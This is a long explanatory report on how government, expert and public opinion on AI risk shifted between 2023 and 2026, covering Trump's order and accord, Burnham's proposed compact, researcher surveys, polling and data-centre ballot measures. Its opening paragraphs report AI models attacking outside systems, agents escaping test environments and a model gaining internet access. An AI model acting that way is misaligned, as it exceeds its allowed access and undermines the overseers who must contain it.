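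During the summer, OpenAI's models began attacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had escaped test environments.

OpenAI paused some of its AI development twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). It also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

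In 2023 Altman complained that the open letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI's pauses were narrow, lasted days instead of months and bound nobody else, so they don't mean the company adopted the letter's position. They did delay OpenAI relative to its rivals, which none of the 2023 signatures had done.

Altman also said in September that OpenAI would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company was at the same time reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic, which was preparing its own share sale, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every risk they can think of in these warnings because investors may sue them, so this one adds little to what Amodei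 had already said.

### What Trump signed and what he said

Trump's administration began to change its policy in the spring of 2026. In May Google, Microsoft and xAI, Musk's AI company, agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). Later that month Trump postponed signing an executive order because he feared the order would weaken America's lead in technology. He signed a similar order on 2 June, less than two weeks later, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*.

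The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier (most advanced) models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, saw a marked change from a largely hands-off approach. Both somewhat overstate how sudden the change was, given the Action Plan and the agreements in May. Readers can compare the text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, with Biden's.

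| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Govern AI under eight principles, beginning with safety | Lead the world in AI and secure computer systems against attack |
| Dangers covered | Many, including weapons, fraud and discrimination | Mainly hacking |
| What developers do | Must report safety tests of the most powerful models | May give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
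| Who decides which models count | A threshold of computing power | The director of the National Security Agency, using classified tests |
| Licensing | None | None, and the order expressly rules out using it to create any |

Trump had restored a small part of what he had revoked, but it covered only one kind of danger and was voluntary. The process was also secret. On 9 September, advocacy groups asked him to publish the framework that agencies had drawn up under the order, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

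Trump's language was slower to change. On 14 September he called the recent warnings about AI a hoax and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). On 25 September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

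Four days later, Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, so the title isn't necessarily a response to the extinction statement. According to Basu, the one-page text sets out four kinds of checks on the companies, including outside reviews and supervision by independent directors. Trump described it as "morally binding" and, according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026), as "almost like a constitution".

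The signatories interpreted the accord differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks, who had called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation that spring, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord does mention future "laws or regulations". In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

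His objection would also have applied to the 2023 commitments, which were just as voluntary and included testing by outsiders. Five of the six signatories had already made those commitments to Biden. The exception was xAI, which announced itself to the public in July 2023. Microsoft and Amazon had joined in 2023 but did not sign in 2026. Judged by its promises alone, the accord put the United States roughly back where it had been in the summer of 2023, although the president had set about undoing Biden's policy in January 2025.

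On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies, and the White House announced deadlines, which the accord had lacked. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

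The controls are to monitor the "alignment" of models, meaning whether they do what people intend, and to keep them from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is the language of the researchers whose warnings Trump had called a hoax less than three months earlier. It is unclear whether he now believes them. He has resisted compulsory rules throughout, and on the day of the accord he vowed not to "stifle" AI. He seems more likely to have given ground on one danger, hacking, than to have changed his mind about AI.

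Vance has been more consistent. In September 2026 he called companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", repeating his argument from Paris (Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that he preferred working with the companies to regulating them. But he also called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address risks while keeping the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). Two weeks later he dismissed fears of a "Skynet", the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, but warned that frontier models already pose serious cybersecurity risks (IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026)).

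### Burnham and the return of loss of control

Britain, under its third prime minister since the Bletchley summit, went further than the United States. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He wanted nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". Under it, people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and bad actors would be kept from getting the technology.

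Sunak had described losing control of AI as an extreme and unlikely case. Burnham treated it as a near prospect, and said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). He had just spoken to Amodei and Hassabis. Much of the evidence for his warning came from the AI Security Institute, which Sunak had founded during the earlier alarm. The institute had briefed Burnham on growing risks, and it published its letter at his request. It found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

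Because the office changed hands twice, these statements are better evidence about British governments than about any one person's change of mind. They also show how quickly an official position can change. On 2 September 2026, Britain and the other G20 members backed an American framework for light regulation. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), issued the same day, opens by promising "a new era of industry". Burnham made his appeal 89 days later.

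### People who did not move

Some critics kept rejecting talk of extinction as it rose and fell in popularity. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the fear that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023 and was still dismissing it in late 2024. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied to the pause letter within days, arguing that a focus on imagined future minds distracted people from existing harms, such as exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They were just as critical of the boom that followed, and in 2025 Bender co-wrote *The AI Con*.

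The incidents of 2026 make LeCun's case harder to defend, because they are things AI systems have done, not just predictions. They are easier to reconcile with Gebru and Bender's argument, since a company that lets its software attack other people's computers is an identifiable culprit causing harm now. But that argument is less useful for deciding what to do if the systems keep getting harder to control.

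The most alarmed people did not change their minds either. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October 2025, three months after the Action Plan, the Future of Life Institute raised its demand from a six-month pause to a ban on developing superintelligence. Government documents from that year did not reflect this continued alarm.

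### Did AI researchers turn with the elites?

The signatories of the 2023 statements were unusually prominent, so they are a poor sample of the scientists and engineers who build AI. Katja Grace and colleagues ran three surveys of a broader group, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction, and by what year machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task.

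| Survey | Replies | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median year for machines to outperform people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |

The 2022 survey came before ChatGPT, and the 2023 one came several months after the extinction statement. Between the two surveys, heads of government began to speak of catastrophe and researchers brought their forecast forward by 13 years, but the researchers' median estimate of the danger stayed at 5%. This is the best evidence that most technical experts did not change their minds about the danger in 2023. But people who are unsure tend to pick round numbers like 5%, so the median can stay the same even when many answers change.

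Politicians could accurately quote the same 2023 survey to support either alarm about AI or dismissal of its risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for a question about extinction or permanent loss of power. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet about two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

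Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience of a Harvard event a version of the extinction question before the event began. The median answer was between 40 and 60%, around ten times the researchers' figure, presumably because people who attend such events are already worried. Grace and colleagues received replies from about 15% of the researchers they invited in 2023, and a similar bias could affect their results in either direction.

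The 2023 survey came too early to show whether researchers grew calmer in 2025 or more worried in 2026. Severin Field published a smaller survey of 111 AI experts in 2025, after governments had changed their tone. In it, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and resources. Field asked different questions from Grace, so his results can't extend her series, but they give no sign that experts stopped worrying when their governments did.

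## AI risk in the press, in polls and at the ballot box

Experts' estimates of the danger from AI barely moved while governments changed their tone, and American public opinion was almost as steady. Americans became more worried in 2023 and stayed worried through the official optimism of 2025. In November 2026 voters rejected data centres, which house the computers that run AI, nearly everywhere they had the chance, but hardly any named AI as their most important issue.

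### What newspapers printed

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) tracks coverage of AI in *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. Paid online workers rated each passage that mentioned AI as optimistic or pessimistic and marked the hopes and fears it raised. Coverage rose sharply after 2009. Optimistic passages outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one (a tone of +0.33 to +0.5), but worries about jobs, ethics and losing control of AI grew in the later years. Despite its title, the study covers only one newspaper, so it reflects elite opinion better than public opinion.

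Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), read 760 articles from British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about companies' products or announcements. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and national rivalry, and left-leaning ones more about discrimination and privacy. Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere (2023) found a similar split in more than 7,500 American articles, with liberal outlets more negative about AI than conservative ones. They attributed this to liberal worries that AI would make social bias worse.

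In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2025), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund collected 5,846 articles from the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They sorted sentences by the situation each described, such as someone facing a danger. After the release, media attention to AI rose tenfold from an already high level. Journalists also quoted experts and political leaders more and linked AI more closely with risk.

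The tone of coverage did not reverse, however. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) used a program to score the sentiment of 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023. Most were neutral to positive. Business stories were the most positive, and stories about regulation and security were neutral to negative.

The two results are compatible, because a program that scores wording may rate an upbeat article about a powerful new model as positive even if it mentions danger. ChatGPT greatly increased the amount of coverage and noticeably changed its content, but probably didn't change whether its overall tone was positive or negative. Both sets of articles end in 2023, so they can't show whether newspapers became more optimistic when governments did in 2025, or turned hostile in 2026.

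### The same questions, year after year

The public was more worried than the press. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. The figures below come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which draws on Gallup's surveys with Bentley University. Tone is calculated from Pew's first two rows.

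| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Pew: more excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Tone, from Pew | −0.35 | −0.43 | −0.68 | −0.65 | −0.67 | −0.70 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |

Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, but the 2021 and 2022 answers are close. Americans who took a side were already leaning against AI before ChatGPT, and in 2023 their opinion became much more negative rather than reversing. The press turned against nuclear power about ten years before the public did, whereas the public was already negative about AI while the press was still neutral or positive.

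Concern rose by 14 points between mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and early August 2023. The pause letter, the extinction statement and a tenfold rise in news coverage also came between those two surveys, so the surveys cannot show which of them worried people.

Outside the United States, concern is often milder. In a 25-country Pew survey published in October 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), on Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, reported a mix of concern and excitement about AI overall but pessimism about jobs and inequality.

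### Did concern fall when governments changed their line?

Americans' concern about AI was 51% in Pew's survey of August 2024 and 50% in June 2025, a change too small to be meaningful. Concern should have fallen after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 if Americans took their view of AI from the White House.

The share of Gallup respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Gallup describes two years of improving attitudes, so the improvement had begun by 2024, while Joe Biden's safety order was still in force. After 2025 the improvement disappeared within a year, although the administration was mostly friendly to AI during that time. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over the same year.

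Pew and Gallup also asked different questions. Pew asked how people feel about AI, while Gallup asked them to judge its effect on society. In 2026, 52% chose Gallup's middle answer, "equal amounts of harm and good". Someone can feel uneasy about AI and still think its good and bad effects balance. In both surveys, concern was no lower in 2026 than in 2024, and young people had become much gloomier.

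Steady overall poll results can hide opposite shifts within each party. According to a Pew analysis reposted in *Maine News* (2026), the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine points between 2023 and June 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%, leaving the parties level. Voters seem to have followed their own party once Trump was in power, though two surveys two years apart can't show how much of the Republican change came before he took office.

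Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that age groups diverged too. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%, dropping in every survey. Groups this small have wider margins of error, but a steady decline over three surveys is unlikely to be chance. Official optimism may have reached some people, but too few to change the national figure.

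### Concern without priority

Unlike these questions, Gallup's oldest question shows whether people think AI matters more than anything else. Interviewers ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% named "advancement of computers/technology" in August and September 2026, and no more than 1% had named it in any month since January. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

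Gallup (2026) interviewed only 1,200 adults in July, so 1% is about a dozen people, and the poll can't detect a doubling from 0.5% to 1%. Some people who worry about AI may have answered "jobs", but only 1% to 3% named unemployment that year. American polls showed the same pattern with pollution in the 1970s.

About half of the 1,502 registered voters in a September 2026 poll thought AI was moving too fast. But AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters said they cared about, Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development*. The poll was for a group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against.

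### How 56% and 1% can both be right

Pollsters' figures for AI's importance in the congressional elections of 3 November 2026 ranged from 1% to 56%. In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). The 1% figure came from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

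NBC asked voters to rate each issue separately, so they could call several issues crucial or major. Government corruption got 90%, the cost of living 89%, the war in Iran 74%, immigration enforcement 73% and AI 56%. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. When pollsters ask voters to name a single issue, the shares can add up to no more than 100%. Every voter could call AI a major factor and none would name it first if they all considered another issue more important.

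| Poll | What voters had to do | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Rate the issue | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | Rate the issue | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Rate how much candidates' positions influenced them | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, second half | First answer yes or no to any influence | 33% influenced |
| TrueDot, whole sample | Name the most important issue | 3% |
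| NBC poll, October | Name the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | Name what drove their vote | 1% |

The table also shows that the results of the two big election surveys were closer than their headlines. In the Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, described in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about one in four chose "crucial", almost the same as NBC's 23%. NBC reached a majority by adding the people who chose "major".

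TrueDot tested another effect of wording in a late October poll of 1,952 registered voters, split at random. Half were asked directly how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them. The other half were first asked whether those positions had influenced them at all. In the second group, 33% reported some influence, and the share was 24 points higher in the first, probably because a question that begins with "how much" leads people to say the issue had some influence. The true figure may be higher than 33%, since "no" was also the quicker answer, but a third is still a more believable estimate than a majority.

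OpenAI paid for the TrueDot poll and had an interest in showing that voters didn't care much about AI. Bores's group had the opposite interest, but AI also ranked near the bottom in its poll and in NBC's own October poll, so who paid for the polls doesn't explain the low rankings.

In Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), Christian Britschgi disputed what the 3% meant. He pointed out that nobody would have named data centres in 2024, and argued that many voters who named the cost of living were thinking partly of electricity bills. The second argument is stronger, because a list of single issues cannot show what voters had in mind when they chose "cost of living". If it is right, these voters cared about the price of electricity, and about AI only as a cause of it.

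### Did it decide any races?

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Their winning candidates for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points.

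Newsweek also scored every sitting member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters". But voters punished Republicans that year, and Republicans generally scored as supporters of data centres, so this count doesn't show that AI views mattered. Showing that would require comparing boosters with sceptics in the same party and in similar districts. Reason's article mentions an analysis that points the other way, in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Both sides may have been running against data centres by then, which would give voters little reason to choose between them on that issue.

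CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives the clearest sign that data centres were a low priority for voters. Most Republican voters opposed having a data centre in their own community, but most of those opponents still voted Republican. Lundry gives the CBS figures for opposition as 62% of Republicans, 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats.

### Forty of forty-one

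Data centres were the only AI-related issue on local ballots. The side that wanted to restrict them won 40 of 41 contests, according to the count Mills cites. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or allowed them. Ohio alone had 21 measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists towns there that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts of power and others that banned them outright. Lundry's tracker covered more contests, and he counted 46 wins in 47, with the six extra contests all being restrictions that passed.

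Across Lundry's 47 measures, the side restricting data centres won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the council's rezoning of about 546 acres for a data centre, even though the deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

Wording mattered here too. The restrictive side averaged 81% on advisory questions that asked whether people wanted data centres, 79% in votes on a specific project, and 51% on rules that set up a procedure without mentioning data centres. Its only defeat was on one of these procedural rules, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. That vote may not reflect any view on data centres.

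These 41 places are not a random sample, since a measure reaches the ballot only where residents or officials already want a vote. But national polls suggest that the answer would be similar elsewhere. The NBC and CBS exit polls both found 76% opposed to a data centre in their community, and a Gallup poll in May found seven in ten. A smaller share, 53%, opposed a nuclear power station in their area in March 2026.

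People oppose data centres more when the site is closer to home, as they did with nuclear power. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. A landslide in a local vote is therefore strong evidence of opinion on local building, but weaker evidence of opinion on AI policy.

### Bills, jobs, children and loss of control

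"Concern about AI" covers several worries that call for different laws. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% chose harms from AI itself, 15% chose strain on the power grid and 13% chose water use. In Texas, 76% of voters in a University of Houston poll expected a new local data centre to raise their bill. Lundry cites Consumer Reports figures showing that roughly 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their electricity bill had risen. Worry about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

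Some of the anger was about who makes the decisions. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% said the data centres themselves had. People in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and said nobody works in them.

Job losses are the most widely shared worry about AI itself. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and only 5% expected more. In Gallup's survey, which asks about the next ten years, 79% expected fewer jobs, up from 73% a year earlier. The change was largest among adults under 30, who in 2024 were less likely than those aged 30 to 64 to expect losses but by 2026 were just as likely. At the panel Mills reported on, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that young union members in Michigan feared spending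 years learning a skill that AI would make worthless.

Voters strongly support child-safety rules for AI when pollsters propose them. In October, the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt's firm, Inquire, asked about 500 likely voters in each of Iowa and Ohio about ten AI rules. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that stronger parental controls got 90% support in Iowa and 93% in Ohio. Bans on chatbot relationships with minors and on self-harm instructions got the least support, at 73% to 77%. Government safety testing before release got 85% in Iowa and 87% in Ohio, and keeping the most dangerous AI from enemies got 94% and 93%.

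These figures are ratings, so they have the same weakness as NBC's 56%. A voter who approves of all ten rules hasn't said which one Congress should pass first, and only one question asked voters to weigh safety measures against a drawback. In that question, 67% in both states preferred reasonable safety measures even if the country was not always first in the AI race. The poll's memo does not name its sponsor.

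Loss of control is harder to track because pollsters have changed the question so often. YouGov found in April 2023 that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. The next month, 61% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation. In August 2025, 71% told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In October 2026, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quoted a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters wanted new regulations. Answers to four different questions can't show a trend, and "risks" in the last one could mean anything from scams to extinction.

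### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested Gebru and Bender's complaint about distraction. They publicly registered their plans, then ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present problems such as bias and false information, or about its benefits. They then rated their worry about each kind of risk.

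Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every condition, they worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. The large sample makes it unlikely that the experiments missed a sizeable short-term distraction effect, but they could not test the effect of months of such headlines.

The participants also rated each risk separately, as NBC's voters did, so they didn't have to choose between them. Newspapers and legislators do have to choose, because front-page space or hearing time given to extinction is not available for biased software. Gebru and Bender's argument was partly about this competition for attention, which the experiments did not test. The experiments do undercut the claim that people who hear about extinction stop caring about smaller risks.

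## How long the reversals took

Some of these reversals took seven months and others more than fifteen years. Press opinion of nuclear power took fifteen years or more to reverse, and most scientists never changed their minds about it.

### One table for every case

A reversal happens in the year the tone changes sign, but few of these cases have the yearly counts or repeated polls needed to find that year. Each column of the table therefore follows its own rule. The old view peaks in the year of its best poll result or, if there are no polls or counts, the year of its most prominent statement. The first sign of the new view is the first public challenge to the old view that other people took up. The new view is dominant once most statements that take a side support it. Policy changes with the first binding decision in line with the new view, such as a law, court ruling or agency rule. A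 view turns back when the tone changes sign again. An asterisk marks a date based on judgement rather than a poll, count or official document.

| Case and group | Direction | Peak of old view | First sign of new view | New view dominant | Policy changed | Turned back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, American elites | Alarm to calm | 1964* | 1964* | 1966* | 1964 | Partly, 2010s* |
| Economic growth, Western elites | Promise to alarm | 1967* | 1962* | 1972*, if ever | No | 1976* |
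| Nuclear power, American press | Promise to alarm | 1955* | 1960s* | Early 1970s* | 1971 | Unknown |
| Nuclear power, American public | Promise to alarm | Mid-1970s | 1978 | Early to mid-1980s* | 1971 | By 2010, lost by 2016, regained by 2025 |
| Recombinant DNA, scientists | Promise to alarm | 1973* | 1971 | 1974* | 1975 | 1977* |
| Recombinant DNA, scientists | Alarm to calm | 1974* | 1975 | 1977* | 1978 | No |
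| GM food, European public | Promise to alarm | 1996* | 1996* | 1999* | 1997 | Not by 2010 |
| Nanotechnology, elites | Promise to alarm | 2000* | 2000 | Never | No | Not applicable |
| AI, governments | Promise to alarm | March 2023* | March 2023 | November 2023* | October 2023 | February 2025* |
| AI, governments | Alarm to promise | November 2023* | 2024* | February 2025* | January 2025 | Partly, 2026* |
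| AI, American public | Promise to alarm | Before 2021, if ever | Unknown | By 2021 | Not applicable | No |

The row on growth is the least certain. Alarm about growth was most prominent from 1972 to 1975, but no government gave up growth as a policy, and no count shows that the alarmed ever outnumbered the optimists. The row on automation is also doubtful because, although attention to automation certainly collapsed, it is harder to say what the few people who still discussed it thought.

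In five rows, policy changed before the new view became dominant. While alarm about automation was at its height, Congress cut taxes, the remedy favored by economists who blamed unemployment on weak demand. A court applied environmental law to nuclear reactors about ten years before most Americans opposed them. In the two AI rows the gap is only a month and could disappear with a different choice of date. Policy clearly followed opinion only for recombinant DNA.

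Dates given only as years are also imprecise, since events in 1964 and 1966 could be just over one year apart or almost three. The AI dates include months because official documents are recent and easy to find. A seven-month swing in the 1950s might not show up in a yearly count, so the older cases may look slower than they were.

### Elites, technical experts and the public

The next table gives the time from the peak of the old view to the dominance of the new one for each group.

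| Case | Elites | Technical experts | Public | First to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, to calm | 2 years | No survey | No repeated poll | Unknown |
| Growth, to alarm | 5 years | No survey | No poll on growth, but concern about pollution surged between 1965 and 1970 | Probably the public |
| Nuclear power, to alarm | 15 years or more | No reversal | 5 to 10 years | Elites |
| Recombinant DNA, to alarm | No earlier view on record | 1 year | No poll | Technical experts |
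| Recombinant DNA, to calm | 1 to 3 years | 3 years | No poll | Technical experts |
| GM food in Europe, to alarm | About 3 years | No sign of one | 3 years | Too close to tell |
| Nanotechnology | No reversal | No reversal | No reversal | Nobody |
| AI, to alarm | 7 months | No reversal | Already negative | Public |
| AI, to promise | 15 months | No sign of one | No reversal | Elites |

The public's reversal on nuclear power took less time than the press's but ended about ten years later. Someone who timed only the press would have concluded that the reversal was over while most Americans still approved of reactors.

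Technical experts reversed only on recombinant DNA, where they changed their minds twice in about four years and moved first both times.

The date of a reversal in public opinion depends on how large a change in polls counts as real. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found in 1992 that American opinion was mostly stable, counting only changes of at least six percentage points. Barabas objected in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability* that this rule ignored sample size. If two polls each question *n* people and opinion is near 50%, chance will produce a difference larger than 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*) only about one time in twenty. That threshold is 6.2 points for 500 people, 4.4 points for 1,000 and 2 points for 5,000. A six-point rule therefore suits polls of about 500 people but misses smaller real changes that larger polls can detect.

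Elites led public opinion on nuclear power, but they may not always do so. In *Citizens' issue priorities respond to national conditions*, Seeberg and Adams (2024) compared the issues that voters called most important with the issues that parties stressed in their manifestos, and with conditions such as unemployment, crime and pollution. They covered 107 elections in 13 Western democracies between 1971 and 2021. Conditions strongly predicted what the public cared about later, but parties' emphasis barely did. Parties' own supporters did come to share their party's priorities, either because they took cues from it or because people with those priorities joined. Seeberg and Adams allow that the two big American parties may lead the public more than parties elsewhere do. They measured salience, not tone, and none of their seven issues was a technology, so this is only indirect evidence about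 opinion on technologies.

### Has public attention sped up?

Many people believe that public attention moves faster than it used to. If they are right, reversals from the 1960s and 1970s may be a poor guide to how long new ones will take.

Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, found a good deal of support for this belief. Using about 43 billion tweets, they listed the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter for every hour. A year of such lists has 365 × 24 × 50 = 438,000 places. In 2013, 25,031 different hashtags filled those places, for an average of 17.5 hours each. In 2016, 36,703 did, for an average of 11.9 hours each. Hashtags also rose and fell more steeply, though their peaks were no higher.

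"Accelerating dynamics of collective attention" found that surges in popularity became steeper for phrases in books over 100 years, for cinema tickets over 40 years, and for Google searches and Reddit comments. Surges in citations of scientific papers and visits to Wikipedia articles hardly changed, perhaps because people use these sources more for knowledge than for novelty.

They explain this with a model in which topics compete for a limited amount of attention. A topic grows as people imitate one another, then gives way to others as they get bored with it. With a single topic, attention peaks at *Kp*/(2*c*), where *p* is the rate at which people produce material about the topic, *c* is the rate at which they consume it, and *K* is a constant. If both rates double, the peak stays at the same height, but the topic rises and falls in half the time and gets half as much attention in total.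 The model fits the data well when only these rates change, though that does not prove the explanation is right. One of the researchers stressed in a press release from the Bernstein Network that the data concern only collective attention and that the effect on individuals remains to be studied.

Later studies of online material partly agree. *Competition Dynamics in the Meme Ecosystem* (2021) reports that the average lifespan of memes on Reddit fell over ten years. *Logarithmic dispersion at marginal stability in collective attention* (2026) follows six yearly groups of prominent Wikipedia articles. The later groups are consistent with faster changes, but the figures vary too irregularly to establish a trend. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that skilled players' opening moves in the board game changed faster after the internet arrived. The pace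 was fastest just after the victory of the program AlphaGo, then slowed.

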